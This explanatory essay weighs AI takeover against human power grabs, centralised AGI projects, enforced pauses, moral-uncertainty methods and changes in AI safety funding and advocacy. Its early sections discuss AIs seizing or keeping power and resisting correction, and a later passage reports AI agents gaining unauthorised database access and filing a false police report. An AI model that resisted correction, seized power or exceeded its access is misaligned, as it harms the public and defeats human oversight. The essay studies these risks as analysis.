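Extreme concentration of power is far from certain. 80,000 Hours notes that mature democracies almost never have coups, and that most powerful people would lose out if someone else took all the power. Plotters would also have to trust their AIs. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that a human coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to keep the power, because the plotters couldn't easily use people to control the AIs. An attempt at rule by a small group could therefore end in an AI takeover.

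### Whether human rulers would do better than unaligned AIs

Tom Davidson leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, he argues that evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, while developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour and can monitor it far more closely. People willing to take over the world are also likely to be worse than average, and some may be sadistic or vengeful. He expects AIs capable of a takeover to avoid disastrous mistakes with threats and commitments, although a human ruler who took AI advice could avoid them too.

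The main counterargument is that a takeover would show that training had failed. People's values vary, but most people like friendship, games and happiness. AI values are much less certain and could be almost worthless from a human point of view. Davidson also admits that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks, which reward finishing the work and teach little about kindness.

An invented example shows how much it matters which AIs and which people seize power. Suppose half of AIs would achieve 20% of the best possible future and the other half nothing, while half of people would achieve 10% and the other half 4%. AIs would then average 10% and people 7%. If only the worse half of each group ever seizes power, people do better, achieving 4% while AIs achieve nothing. But suppose AIs seize power because developers failed to make them accept correction, and that failure is unrelated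 to the AIs' other values. The AIs that take over then still average 10%, while the people who take over still come from the worse half and average 4%.

Davidson thinks the truth is closer to the last case, because willingness to take over depends more on whether an agent respects limits than on what it ultimately wants. That is plausible, but it assumes that developers can give AIs good values while failing to make them accept correction. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had considered the question earlier and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation than AI takeover. The total and quality rows of the ranking table follow that judgement. Anyone persuaded by Davidson would rank rule by a small group below at least one kind of AI takeover.

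This comparison of values leaves out the advantage of keeping options open. A ruler whose AIs really obey could still share power later, though a secure ruler would face little pressure to do so.

### A merger that trades one danger for another

Governments could try to reduce racing by merging all Western developers of the most advanced AI into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds that this would probably reduce racing between Western companies but concentrate power further. No competitor would have the expertise to expose misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to others. Laws could require openness and wide access, but an enormously powerful project might ignore them.

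Suppose a merger cuts the risk of AI takeover from 20% to 15%, but raises the risk of lasting rule by a small group from 5% to 12%. The chance of a free future then falls from 75% to 73%. The next table gives invented figures for how bad each disaster is on each view. In the first three rows, 100 means losing everything a free future would have been worth. In the last row, 100 is the extra suffering under a small group. Because the scales differ, the last row's result in the final column can't be compared with the others, and the column shows only whether each view favours the merger.

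| View | Harm from takeover | Harm from rule by a small group | Extra points of small-group risk worth accepting per point off takeover | Net effect of the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting | 98 | 20 | 4.9 | +3.5 |
| Total | 75 | 50 | 1.5 | +0.25 |
| Quality of the future | 90 | 80 | 1.1 | −1.1 |
| Suffering-focused | 20 | 100 | 0.2 | −6.0 |

The merger adds 7 points of one risk and removes 5 of the other, or 1.4 points added for each point removed. Someone who counts only the living supports it easily, because they expect to live long and comfortably under the rulers. If the rulers hoarded medicine and this raised the harm in the first row above 70, this person would oppose the merger too.

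The merger's effects on risk can matter as much as the moral view. Everyone except the suffering-focused person would support it if better checks held the increase in small-group risk to 3 points, but everyone would oppose it if takeover risk fell by only 1 point. Forethought's best guess is close to the second case. It expects that a merger would not significantly reduce takeover risk, because China would respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the models. It therefore thinks centralisation is probably harmful overall, though it is very unsure.

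Keeping several AGI projects may not keep power spread out. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI would decide what happens next, including whether to give power back. An international project might at least include more countries in that decision. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively favours such a project, but says concentration of power is one of the main worries about it.

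### How much to fear a rival's victory

In Carlsmith's example of two countries, the risk of extinction is 50% if your country rushes to build superintelligence first and 10% if neither rushes. Suppose extinction is worth 0, a world order led by your country is worth 100, one led by the rival is worth q, and the outcome if both wait and survive is worth the average of 100 and q. If the rival waits, rushing has an expected value of 50 and waiting has an expected value of 45 + 0.45q. Rushing is then better only if q is below about 11, so you would have to think a world led by the rival is less than about 11% as good as one led by your country.

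Someone who counts only people alive today might think even an authoritarian winner would meet that standard, if it cured diseases and kept most people comfortable. A longtermist might disagree if they expect the rival to impose one doctrine on the universe forever. If the rival would bring more misery than happiness, q would be negative and the case for rushing would be even stronger.

Carlsmith thinks people worried about AI safety sometimes dismiss the risk of permanent authoritarianism too easily. An agreement to slow down could give authoritarian states time to catch up, or access to secret methods. But a democratic country's victory is worth 100 in this example only if its government or companies share power afterwards. If one company's executives would keep that power for themselves, a small group would rule whichever side won, and winning the race is worth much less.

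### Dividing effort between alignment and checks on power

Alignment work and checks on power depend on each other. If AI systems ignore their makers, nobody can rule through them for long, so checks on rulers matter mainly if alignment succeeds. But better control over AI gives a would-be dictator more reliable soldiers. Training AI systems to follow the law, even when a leader orders otherwise, could reduce that danger without making the systems less safe.

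When 80,000 Hours published its profile of the problem in 2025, it knew of only a few dozen people working to prevent extreme concentration of power through AI, and of only one public grant round for that work, worth $4 million. Such a small field may still have easy ways to make progress, but 80,000 Hours advises most people to keep the risk in mind instead of working on it directly. Publicity could give ambitious people ideas or start a scramble for power. Tighter government control of companies could also make a coup by executives harder but a coup by officials easier.

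The best early investments are probably measures that help against both AI takeover and rule by a small group. Audits can look for hidden goals whether a person or an AI put them there, and strong computer security makes it harder for either to tamper with training. Once those measures have enough money, someone who counts only people alive today would usually spend more on alignment, while someone focused on suffering would spend more on keeping cruel people away from power.

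### Pauses that governments enforce

A pause gives people more time to align AI, but someone has to enforce it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that could halt development for decades. The agreement would ban large training runs, restrict some research, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 advanced AI chips outside monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies would help find hidden chips, and inspectors would interview researchers.

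Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse these powers, but think the present course is much more dangerous. They argue that if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. Inspectors who can't use superintelligence would be easier to resist than rulers who can. But if the countries that ran the pause also decide who may build the first superintelligence, this advantage shrinks when the pause ends.

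thedavidsj, in *Draconian measures can increase the risk of irrevocable catastrophe*, shares Bostrom's fear that enforcement could end in permanent dictatorship, particularly if democracy is already weakening. The danger grows as algorithms improve. Carlsmith calculates that at recent rates of progress, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. A long pause would therefore have to stop research as well as large training runs, and being confident that nobody was doing it in secret could require frightening levels of surveillance.

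Carlsmith is less worried about national regulators, because they can approve or forbid AI systems without owning any, just as aviation regulators certify planes without building them. It is much harder to find a neutral inspector whom rival states would all trust with their secrets. This difficulty favours a pause of a few years, enforced mainly through the monitoring of chips, over one that lasts for decades and also requires control of research. Someone who thinks alignment will take decades would have to accept the longer, more intrusive pause or a higher risk of AI takeover.

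## Choosing AI priorities under moral uncertainty

Few people are certain of a single moral view. An official deciding about AI might think that only people alive today count, but suspect that the total view could be right and worry that both views neglect suffering. *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) argues that any honest inquirer should be unsure which theory of population ethics is right, because each has some implication that is hard to accept. The official can't wait for philosophers to settle the question, because companies will keep developing AI in the meantime.

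Philosophers call a person's degree of confidence in a view their credence in it. The official could follow the view with the highest credence. They could also weight each view by their credence in it, or imagine the views as delegates who bargain over a policy.

### Three views and four policies

Suppose the official gives 50% credence to the person-affecting view, 30% to the total view and 20% to a suffering-focused view on which only s-risks matter. They can proceed at full speed, or spend heavily on safety with either no delay, a one-year pause just before launch, or a thirty-year pause.

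| Policy | Launch kills everyone | A living person gets a very long life | Humanity gets a good long-run future | An s-risk happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 20% | 80% | 80% | 2.0% |
| Spending, no delay | 16% | 84% | 84% | 1.0% |
| One-year late pause | 12% | 87% | 88% | 1.2% |
| Thirty-year pause | 2% | 61% | 93% | 1.8% |

The risks are invented. The deaths during each pause are calculated from a death rate that starts at 0.76% a year and rises as people age, so about 35% of people alive today would die within thirty years. The thirty-year pause also has a 5% chance of ending in another disaster, such as a plague that kills everyone. Spending halves the s-risk because part of the money goes toward making AI systems fail harmlessly, but pauses let more states catch up and threaten one another.

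Spending without delay beats full speed on all three views, so the official can rule out full speed. The views disagree about which remaining option is best. The one-year pause is best for people alive today, the thirty-year pause on the total view, and spending without delay for preventing s-risks.

The next table shows the official's best policy under each method. The last column gives the credence in the total view above which the thirty-year pause wins, if the credences in the other two views stay in a ratio of five to two.

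| Method | Best policy now | Credence in the total view needed for a thirty-year pause |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the likeliest view | One-year pause | 42% |
| Weight by credence, with a year of life as the common unit | Thirty-year pause | 4% |
| Weight by credence, with equal stakes for each view | One-year pause | 70% |
| Bargain, with full speed if talks fail | One-year pause | 100% |

### Following the likeliest view

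This method is simple, and it doesn't require the official to compare the stakes on different views. But a tiny change in credence can greatly change the answer. With 41% credence in the total view, the official would pause for one year, and with 43% they would pause for thirty.

Greaves and Ord add that someone who divides their credence among many views might have only 10% in their favourite. If this person followed that view alone, they could choose a policy that they are 90% sure is much worse than another.

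The answer also depends on how one counts the views. Suppose the official notices that their person-affecting view comes in two versions, presentism and necessitarianism, and gives each 25%. The total view is now the most likely at 30%, so the official should switch to a thirty-year pause, even though they have learned nothing new about AI and the two versions recommend nearly the same launch date.

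### Weighting each view by credence

People handle uncertainty about facts by weighing both probabilities and stakes. They insure their homes because a fire, though unlikely, would cost far more than the premium. Similarly, an unlikely moral view can determine which option to choose if far more is at stake on that view than on the others.

It is difficult to measure the stakes on different moral views in the same unit. Marginal Revolution's *The difficulty of cross-theoretical aggregation* (2015) contrasts the problem with basketball statistics, where everyone agrees on what a point is. Greaves and Ord give an example in which 4 people with a welfare of 50 each could be replaced by 16 people with 25 each. Total welfare rises from 200 to 400, while average welfare falls from 50 to 25. Someone split evenly between the total and average views can't just weigh the gain of 200 against the loss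 of 25, because neither view determines how its units compare with the other's. They could just as well multiply every number on the average view by a million, which would make the loss 25 million.

One way to compare stakes across moral views is to use something that has the same value on each view as a common unit. For the person-affecting and total views, this could be an extra year of life for someone already alive. Another way is to rescale every view so that the same amount is at stake on each. Some philosophers think instead that each theory already has its own absolute stakes, so a mild and an intense version of the total view are different theories.

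The last idea makes the method easy to distort. Davis (2025), in *We Should Be More Uncertain About Cause Prioritization Based on Philosophical Arguments*, imagines someone who has 10% credence in an ordinary moral theory and 0.1% in a version with stakes 100,000 times as high. The higher-stakes version would count 1,000 times as much. Greaves and Ord reply that people should give such "hysterical" theories very low credence, but a low credence doesn't help if someone can always imagine higher stakes.

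#### Why large populations favour the total view

Greaves and Ord show that when the possible future population is large enough, the total view tends to decide whether to risk extinction, even if one has only a tiny nonzero credence in it. As the population at risk grows, the loss from extinction grows without limit on the total view, while the benefit of taking the risk stays limited on the average view and on person-affecting views because it goes to people alive today.

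They also estimate whether this would happen in practice. In their example, humanity can expect another million years, with 7 billion people in each century, and the present generation can cut the risk of extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. The total view then favours the sacrifice 99 times as strongly as a person-affecting view opposes it, so the total view determines the verdict if our credence in it is more than about 1% of our credence in the person-affecting view.

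The official's case gives a similar result. The living would gain about 11 trillion years of life from a successful launch, and the future in Greaves and Ord's example contains over 600 times as many. Compared with the one-year pause, the thirty-year pause lowers the living's chance of a very long life by 26 percentage points and raises the chance of that future by 5 points. If the official had credence only in these two views, the total view would determine the choice once the official's credence in it reached about 0.8% of their credence in the other.

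The 4% in the table is higher because a long pause also increases s-risk. Greaves and Ord don't examine a suffering-focused view, and other theories won't necessarily outweigh it, because a larger future can contain more misery. The 4% assumes that an s-risk is as bad on the suffering-focused view as losing the whole future is on the total view, but nobody knows how to work out the right ratio. If an s-risk were between about 12 and 30 times as bad, the official should choose the one-year pause at their present credences, and if it were worse still, they should spend without any delay.

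Critical-level views also complicate the result. Someone with 40% credence in the total view and 10% in a view with a critical level of 30 should act as if the weighted average, 6, were the critical level. That makes little difference if future lives would be excellent, but the same reasoning would count against survival if they would be mediocre and the average critical level were high.

#### The charge of fanaticism

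Many people think that a theory they consider almost certainly false shouldn't control their decisions. Greaves and Ord discuss Bostrom's case of an unarmed mugger who promises an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. The mugger can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look worthwhile, however unlikely the promise is to be kept. Weighting moral theories by their stakes seems to create the same problem, because a very unlikely theory can control the decision if its stakes are high enough.

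One reply is that the extinction case is more like buying insurance. A credence of at least 1% in the total view seems reasonable given the state of the debate. Most people already think extinction would be very bad, so the total view overrides only mild objections.

This is a good defence of giving up 0.1% of lifetime welfare for safety, but a weaker one of a thirty-year pause, which would take away about 30% of living people's chance of a very long life. Someone who thinks only living people count would have a strong objection to the pause. Greaves and Ord accept that it would not be unreasonable to reject the whole method because of such results.

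#### Giving every view equal stakes

The official can prevent one view from dominating by scoring each view's best policy at 100 and its worst at 0. Averaging these scores, weighted by the official's credence in each view, gives the one-year pause about 85, spending without delay 73, full speed 37 and the thirty-year pause 34.

These scores depend on which policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds a reckless launch that has a 90% chance of killing everyone and the same s-risk as full speed. Nobody would choose it, but it stretches the scale on the person-affecting and total views, which shrinks the differences between the sensible policies. The suffering-focused view then has more influence, so spending without delay narrowly beats the one-year pause.

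### Bargaining in a moral parliament

Bostrom declined to endorse the person-affecting view outright, and in the same reply suggested that it might be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where each view gets delegates in proportion to one's credence in it and the delegates negotiate. His timing models then describe what the person-affecting caucus should ask for, and other caucuses may ask for something else.

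One standard rule, Nash bargaining, compares each policy with the default, which is what would happen if talks failed. It raises each group's gain over the default to the power of that group's share of the seats, multiplies the results, and selects the policy with the largest product. If the default is full speed, the gains in percentage points are as follows.

| Policy | Person-affecting delegates (50%) | Total-view delegates (30%) | Suffering-focused delegates (20%) | Weighted product |
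|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, no delay | 4 | 4 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| One-year late pause | 7 | 8 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Thirty-year pause | −19 | 13 | 0.2 | blocked |

The one-year pause wins. Spending without delay would win only if the suffering-focused delegates held more than about 73% of the seats. The thirty-year pause can't win while there are any person-affecting delegates, because those delegates would do better if talks failed. This method doesn't need a common unit for measuring the groups' gains, since doubling all of one group's gains would not change which policy wins.

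But the outcome depends heavily on the default. If a thirty-year ban were already in force, the total-view delegates would refuse to change it, because every other policy would be worse for them. The official would then support a one-year or thirty-year pause depending on which was already law. Davis also asks how hard the delegates should bargain. Delegates who demand everything could resemble tough coalition partners, or terrorists whom no parliament would admit, and the theory provides no way to decide which comparison is right.

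Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant develop a bargaining method that gives each charity a share of a donation in proportion to the donor's credence in the theories that recommend it. The official could divide a safety budget this way, but not a launch date. Averaging the three preferred delays, weighted by credence, would give 9.5 years, which none of the delegates prefers.

### What Rethink Priorities' tools find

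The research organisation Rethink Priorities has built a public online moral parliament. In one test, it modelled the effective altruism movement using a 2019 survey of the movement's members. Utilitarians of various kinds got two-thirds of the seats, and a quarter of those went to negative utilitarians. The delegates chose among nine hypothetical projects: three in global health, three for animals, and three against catastrophic risks, including one on AI.

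- Following the likeliest view strongly favoured the catastrophic-risk projects.
- Weighting by credence divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare.
- Ranked-choice voting gave everything to shrimp welfare.
- Nash bargaining, and a market in which each view spends its own share, spread the money most widely.

The results depended on the projects' assumed effects as well as on the method. When all views had equal seats, one of the catastrophic-risk projects, a campaign for safety laws, did poorly under both credence-weighting and Nash bargaining. Both methods favoured it once the modellers made its effects ten times as large. Delegates who counted only the living didn't change their assessment, because the extra benefits went to future people.

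Davis, who runs the organisation, later tried other sets of credences. He found that, with the same credences, at least 75% of the money could go to any one of health, animals or catastrophic risks, depending on the method used.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* uses an example donor to illustrate a newer tool. The donor gives $10 million, gives moral weight only to humans and cares about the far future. The donor is 20% confident in taking expected values at face value and 80% confident in a sceptical approach that gives much less weight to the best 2.5% of outcomes. The fund scores below show how much the results depend on those outcomes.

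| Fund | Expected value at face value | With the best outcomes discounted |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10³¹ | −5.18 × 10²⁹ |
| Nuclear weapons | 1.11 × 10³¹ | −5.21 × 10²⁹ |
| AI safety | 1.10 × 10³⁰ | −2.71 × 10³¹ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

If each approach controls its share of the money, GiveWell gets $8 million and biosecurity gets $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, biosecurity gets everything, even though the donor is only 20% confident in the approach that favours it. Based on the scores, biosecurity would keep winning until that confidence fell to about 4.4%. The AI fund's average score is positive only if the donor is more than 96% confident in taking expected values at face value.

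AI safety grants could backfire, but the sceptical approach exaggerates this risk. It discounts the best outcomes but gives the worst full weight, so a fund with large possible benefits and harms can get a negative score even if it does more good than harm on average.

In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides real donations with a version of this model. At launch, the model combined 14 worldviews and nine methods. Five of the worldviews, which together held 30% of the credence, ignored effects more than a century away. According to Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, the model now averages six methods. A commenter on the launch post put the share for animal welfare at 46% and doubted that this made sense given AI progress.

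Davis replied that the model already cut the value of all work outside AI by 40%, to account for the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or makes that work pointless. He chose that figure after informally asking several people. Raising it to 90% would give AI only slightly more money and would reduce total funding for catastrophic risks, because the cut also applies to biosecurity and nuclear work. Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund* reports less confidence in how the model splits money among AI, biological and nuclear risks than in its other results. These tools therefore give little support to spending everything on AI safety, and they don't address how long a pause should last.

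### Priorities that survive on every view

Someone who can't decide between the methods can look for policies that do well on all the views, as spending did compared with full speed. A good test of such a policy is how it does on the view most likely to count against it.

Safety research that causes no delay is easy to support for longtermists and for people who prioritize those alive today. The most serious opposition comes from people with strongly suffering-focused views, who fear a near miss. But in the earlier example of an alignment technique, even a strict negative utilitarian supported the version that halved the chance of a near miss. The research is therefore acceptable on all these views if enough of it goes towards making AI systems fail harmlessly.

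Computer security and audits for hidden goals help against both AI takeover and coups. The people most likely to oppose these measures are those who give moral weight only to people alive now and object to any delay. But even by their standards, a two-month audit would be worthwhile if it cut a 20% launch risk by about 0.1 percentage points, so they should accept all but the least effective audits.

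Some opponents of checks on the power of governments and AI companies expect a small ruling group to share its wealth and medicine. In the ranking of disasters, that outcome was the mildest for people now living, but it was still worse than a free future, so these opponents should support checks with little downside. Using the invented figures from the merger example, they should reject a check that adds one percentage point of takeover risk unless it reduces the risk of small-group rule by about five points.

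Preparing for a short pause near the end of development is also fairly safe. Governments could agree in advance how to confirm that large data centres are idle, and companies could decide which test results would make them stop. Someone who counts only people alive today might want no pause if the launch risk turned out to be 5%, but would have lost little by preparing for one. People worried about s-risks would want inspectors' powers to be narrow and temporary.

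Rules to protect digital minds fail the test of offering something to every moral view, because they do nothing for someone who counts only living humans. They could still be adopted through bargaining. Delegates for that view could accept protections that demand little of living people in exchange for a shorter pause in AI development, and both sides might gain.

### Decisions that stay sensitive

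Whether even a short pause is worthwhile depends partly on how much it reduces the launch risk. In the official's example, a one-year pause cuts that risk by 4 percentage points. If it cut the risk by only half a point, spending without delay would be better under every method except weighting by credence with a common unit, under which a thirty-year pause would still be best.

How long a long pause should last depends far more on moral views. In the earlier break-even example, people who count only the living and longtermists agreed on roughly the first eight years of waiting but disagreed about the next two decades. The method chosen for handling moral uncertainty can determine which view prevails on those two decades.

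If a pause lapsed unless renewed, governments could put off that choice until they knew how fast the risk was falling. The drawback of renewing it is that by the ninth year, about 1% of the people alive at the start would be dying each year. There is also no neutral default if governments can't agree, because ending the pause would give the stronger bargaining position to people who count only the living, and continuing it would give that position to longtermists.

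## How AI safety advocacy and funding moved from future generations to people alive today

Campaigners and funders who want support from people with different moral views must choose which reasons to give first. Until about 2022, many of the best-known advocates of AI safety began with the vast number of people who might live in the future. Most now begin with the people who could die within a few years.

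### From the year 30,000 to everyone you know

Ord (2020) and MacAskill (2022) each wrote a book arguing for longtermism. According to Crary (2023), a critic of longtermism, longtermists considered AI and engineered pathogens the most likely threats to humanity's survival.

In April 2022, Scott Alexander argued in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”* (2022) that advocates rarely needed the philosophy. He cited a forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra that gave transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, a 10% chance of arriving by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052. If so, unaligned AI might kill anyone under about 50 and everyone they know. People can find that alarming without caring about their descendants in the year 30,000. Matthew Yglesias made a similar point that year in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*

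Alexander also thought that longtermists and thoughtful short-termists would seldom disagree in practice. He imagined a choice between certainly lifting a billion people out of poverty and removing a 1% chance of a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the two options are equally good for people alive today, while a longtermist would much prefer to remove the risk of war. But nobody can offer the first option, and realistic choices favor reducing extinction risk even if only people alive today count. Spending $30 million on extinction risk would match the best global health charities if it cut the risk by one in a million, and it should achieve far more than that. This is a good argument about how to spend money, but it doesn't cover how long to delay AI, on which the two groups can differ by decades.

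MacAskill replied in a comment on the post that people should promote their goals rather than the means they currently favour. Someone who gives up beef for their health may eat more chicken, which doesn't help a campaigner who cares about animals. Similarly, people who learn about AI only as a threat to themselves might notice how much it could do for them, judge the risk small by comparison, and want to speed it up. Bostrom later made a version of that argument in his timing models, as did Barnett in his case for acceleration.

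### Whose interests the public appeals name

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI under present conditions, the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Two months later, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement didn't specify whether this was for the sake of people alive today or future generations, so both longtermists and people concerned only with those alive today could sign it.

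Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book makes its appeal in its title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect. A headline in The Spectator's *Why we must pull the plug on superintelligence* quoted a guess that a child born today is more likely to be killed by AI than to finish high school.

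In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. Requiring public support would give people alive today a say as well as protection. More than 50,000 people signed the call, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

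The employees' letter of July 2026 says that society may need the option to buy time, but mentions neither extinction nor future generations. Soares complained that this was too soft. He argued that experts would close a bridge at once even if they disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and let more people sign. The signatories' comments support this. Leo Gao of OpenAI and a colleague were both thinking of people alive today, but Gao wrote that people must coordinate to slow down in order to survive, while the colleague supported pacing and promised to fight a permanent pause, because he wants AI to eliminate death and disease.

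Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, was much blunter in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, published in *Time* in October (Irving, 2026). He put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% and wrote that actions over the next two to ten years would decide it. His rough figure reflects basic disagreements that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course, and he wants a pause now.

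The November suit against five AI developers cites both that fear and harm that has already happened. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists incidents such as AI agents gaining unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also warns of the death of everyone on the planet. The plaintiffs are online safety and consumer groups. Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Consumer law deals with harm to the public, so the complaint is poor evidence of what the plaintiffs think about future generations.

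### What funders say and what they fund

The philanthropic organisation Open Philanthropy dropped "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" from the name of its "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" team, though the team still wanted to support people who were "protecting the future of human civilization". In 2023, *Tom Barnes's Quick takes* listed this among several similar changes. The Longtermism Fund had become the Emerging Challenges Fund, and the charity Giving What We Can had a new fund for "Risk and Resilience". The common theme was now global catastrophic risks, meaning disasters that could do serious damage worldwide.

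In 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its "Potential Risks from Advanced AI" programme "Navigating Transformative AI". It said some people had wrongly thought it opposed AI or technology in general. Its views on losing control of AI hadn't changed, and the vast majority of its grants would still go to reducing risk. It was also interested in the kind of work MacAskill recommends, which aims to make good futures better.

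That November, the whole organisation became Coefficient Giving (2025). Its announcement justifies spending on AI safety as a response to market failure, because companies gain at once from more capable AI while the risks are uncertain and distant, and fall on others. This argument applies whether or not those others have been born yet. A 2026 update, *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, justifies haste on the grounds that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that organisations need time to grow before an expected wave of new donations. The update also gives these sums.

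| Coefficient Giving's commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | over $1 billion expected |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million so far |

The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation that Irving leads. Redwood Research is due to get more than $70 million over two years.

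More money and the prospect of new donors explain most of this increase better than a change of moral theory does, and the increase doesn't show that Coefficient Giving now cares less about future people. Its funding for the same kinds of AI work has grown about sixfold in two years, and its biosecurity funding at least fivefold. The growth didn't come at the expense of the global poor, since EA Funds reports that Coefficient Giving also raised its 2026 funding for the health and poverty charities that GiveWell recommends from $175 million to $1 billion, as a one-off surge. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts the funder's 2025 total across all causes at over $1 billion, so these AI grants made up at most about a third of it.

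EA Funds changed both what it supports and how it describes its work. In 2026 it closed the Long-Term Future Fund, which had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017, and opened a Transformative AI Fund. The old fund's total was about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026 alone. The new fund pays for biosecurity and nuclear work only where they involve AI, so people working on pandemics unrelated to AI have lost a possible funder. According to its *Transformative AI Fund* page, EA Funds still invites applications on two longtermist topics, flourishing futures and digital sentience, but expects to make few such grants.

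The Emerging Challenges Fund (ECF) changed less. Its grants in 2025 went to AI policy and research, including discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* says that its investigations generally focus on how much a project reduces global catastrophic risks. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025 across all its funds and advisory work.

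80,000 Hours, which gives career advice rather than grants, published an introduction called *Longtermism: a call to protect future generations* in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that it would focus more on AGI. By 2026 its podcast described its aim as helping the world "safely navigate the transition to transformative AI" (interview with Irving by Reed, 2026). The new aim doesn't include a reason to care about that transition, so readers have to supply their own.

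### What persuades people

MacAskill's 2022 comment summarised Rethink Priorities' message tests but gave no sample sizes. One of the three best-performing messages said that the odds of your children or grandchildren facing some great threat are uncomfortably high. Another was about a good future for "the children of their children". Both appealed to people's concern for two or three generations of their family, rather than for the far future, as longtermism does, or for their own lives, as Alexander's warning does. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When people rated how much governments should prepare for about ten dangers, AI came last, though this was before ChatGPT and the result would probably be different now.

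In 2019, Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare peace, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity and one that kills everybody. Longtermists think going from 80% to 100% is far worse than going from peace to 80%, because extinction also ends the future. Most participants disagreed, though they did want to prevent extinction. More agreed when asked to think about long-term consequences, or when told that survivors would build a utopia. The long-term argument can therefore persuade people, but they don't usually think of it unprompted.

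Coleman, Caviola and colleagues later studied about 2,500 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted much more spending on preventing extinction but saw it as one of several important issues. The typical American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and thought it would have to be about 30% before preventing it became the top priority. If this is right, advocates gain more by convincing people that the risk is high than that future people count.

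The Future of Life Institute polled 2,000 American adults in 2025 and found that 64% wanted superintelligence either delayed until it was safe and controllable or never built, while 5% supported the present course. The poll suggests wide support for caution, but the institute didn't ask respondents whose lives they had in mind.

### Why the emphasis changed

Shorter timelines are the best-supported explanation for this shift. Alexander's argument depends on AI arriving within his readers' lifetimes, and it became stronger as forecasts shortened from decades to years. Coefficient Giving cites shorter timelines as a main reason for its larger grants. But a longtermist who expects AI next year still has the same reasons to care about later generations, so shorter timelines don't explain why advocates wanted to leave those generations out, only why they could.

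One possible reason for the change is damage to longtermism's reputation. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in a fraud scandal. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had financed the FTX Future Fund, one of the main longtermist funders. The renamings that Barnes noticed came in the months after the collapse. But the collapse can't have started the change, since Alexander's post came seven months before it. OpenAI also released ChatGPT that November, so it is hard to separate the scandal's effect from that of sudden public interest in AI.

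There is more direct evidence that organisations wanted to reach wider audiences. Open Philanthropy said it chose its programme's new name partly to correct a misunderstanding. A researcher at Giving What We Can denied that public relations motivated that organisation's change, and explained that donors with different values can support the same cause for different reasons. That explanation is also a reason to drop a label that only some donors accept.

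There is much less evidence that many people stopped believing in longtermism. The shift may have come more from new leaders than from existing leaders changing their minds. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger joined the organisation to research global public health and was at first a bit sceptical of its interest in AI risk. Other new supporters may never have been longtermists. The employees' letter and the suit brought in software engineers and consumer groups whose arguments never relied on the far future.

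### Whether the new framing hides the old motives

Barnes thought that talking about catastrophic risks might bring more money to longtermist causes but harm other longtermist work and the community's habits of reasoning. If people give one reason in public and act on another, outsiders can't challenge the real one, and insiders may stop examining it. Alexander had partly anticipated this problem when he wrote that philosophers who are really motivated by longtermism should say so.

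A concealed motive doesn't make an argument wrong. If AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, that matters to people alive today, whoever points it out. Many advocates also care about both people alive today and future generations, and most of the public case for safety research is sound for either reason. The charge of concealment becomes serious when the two reasons support different policies and an advocate uses the popular one to win support for a policy that only the other justifies.

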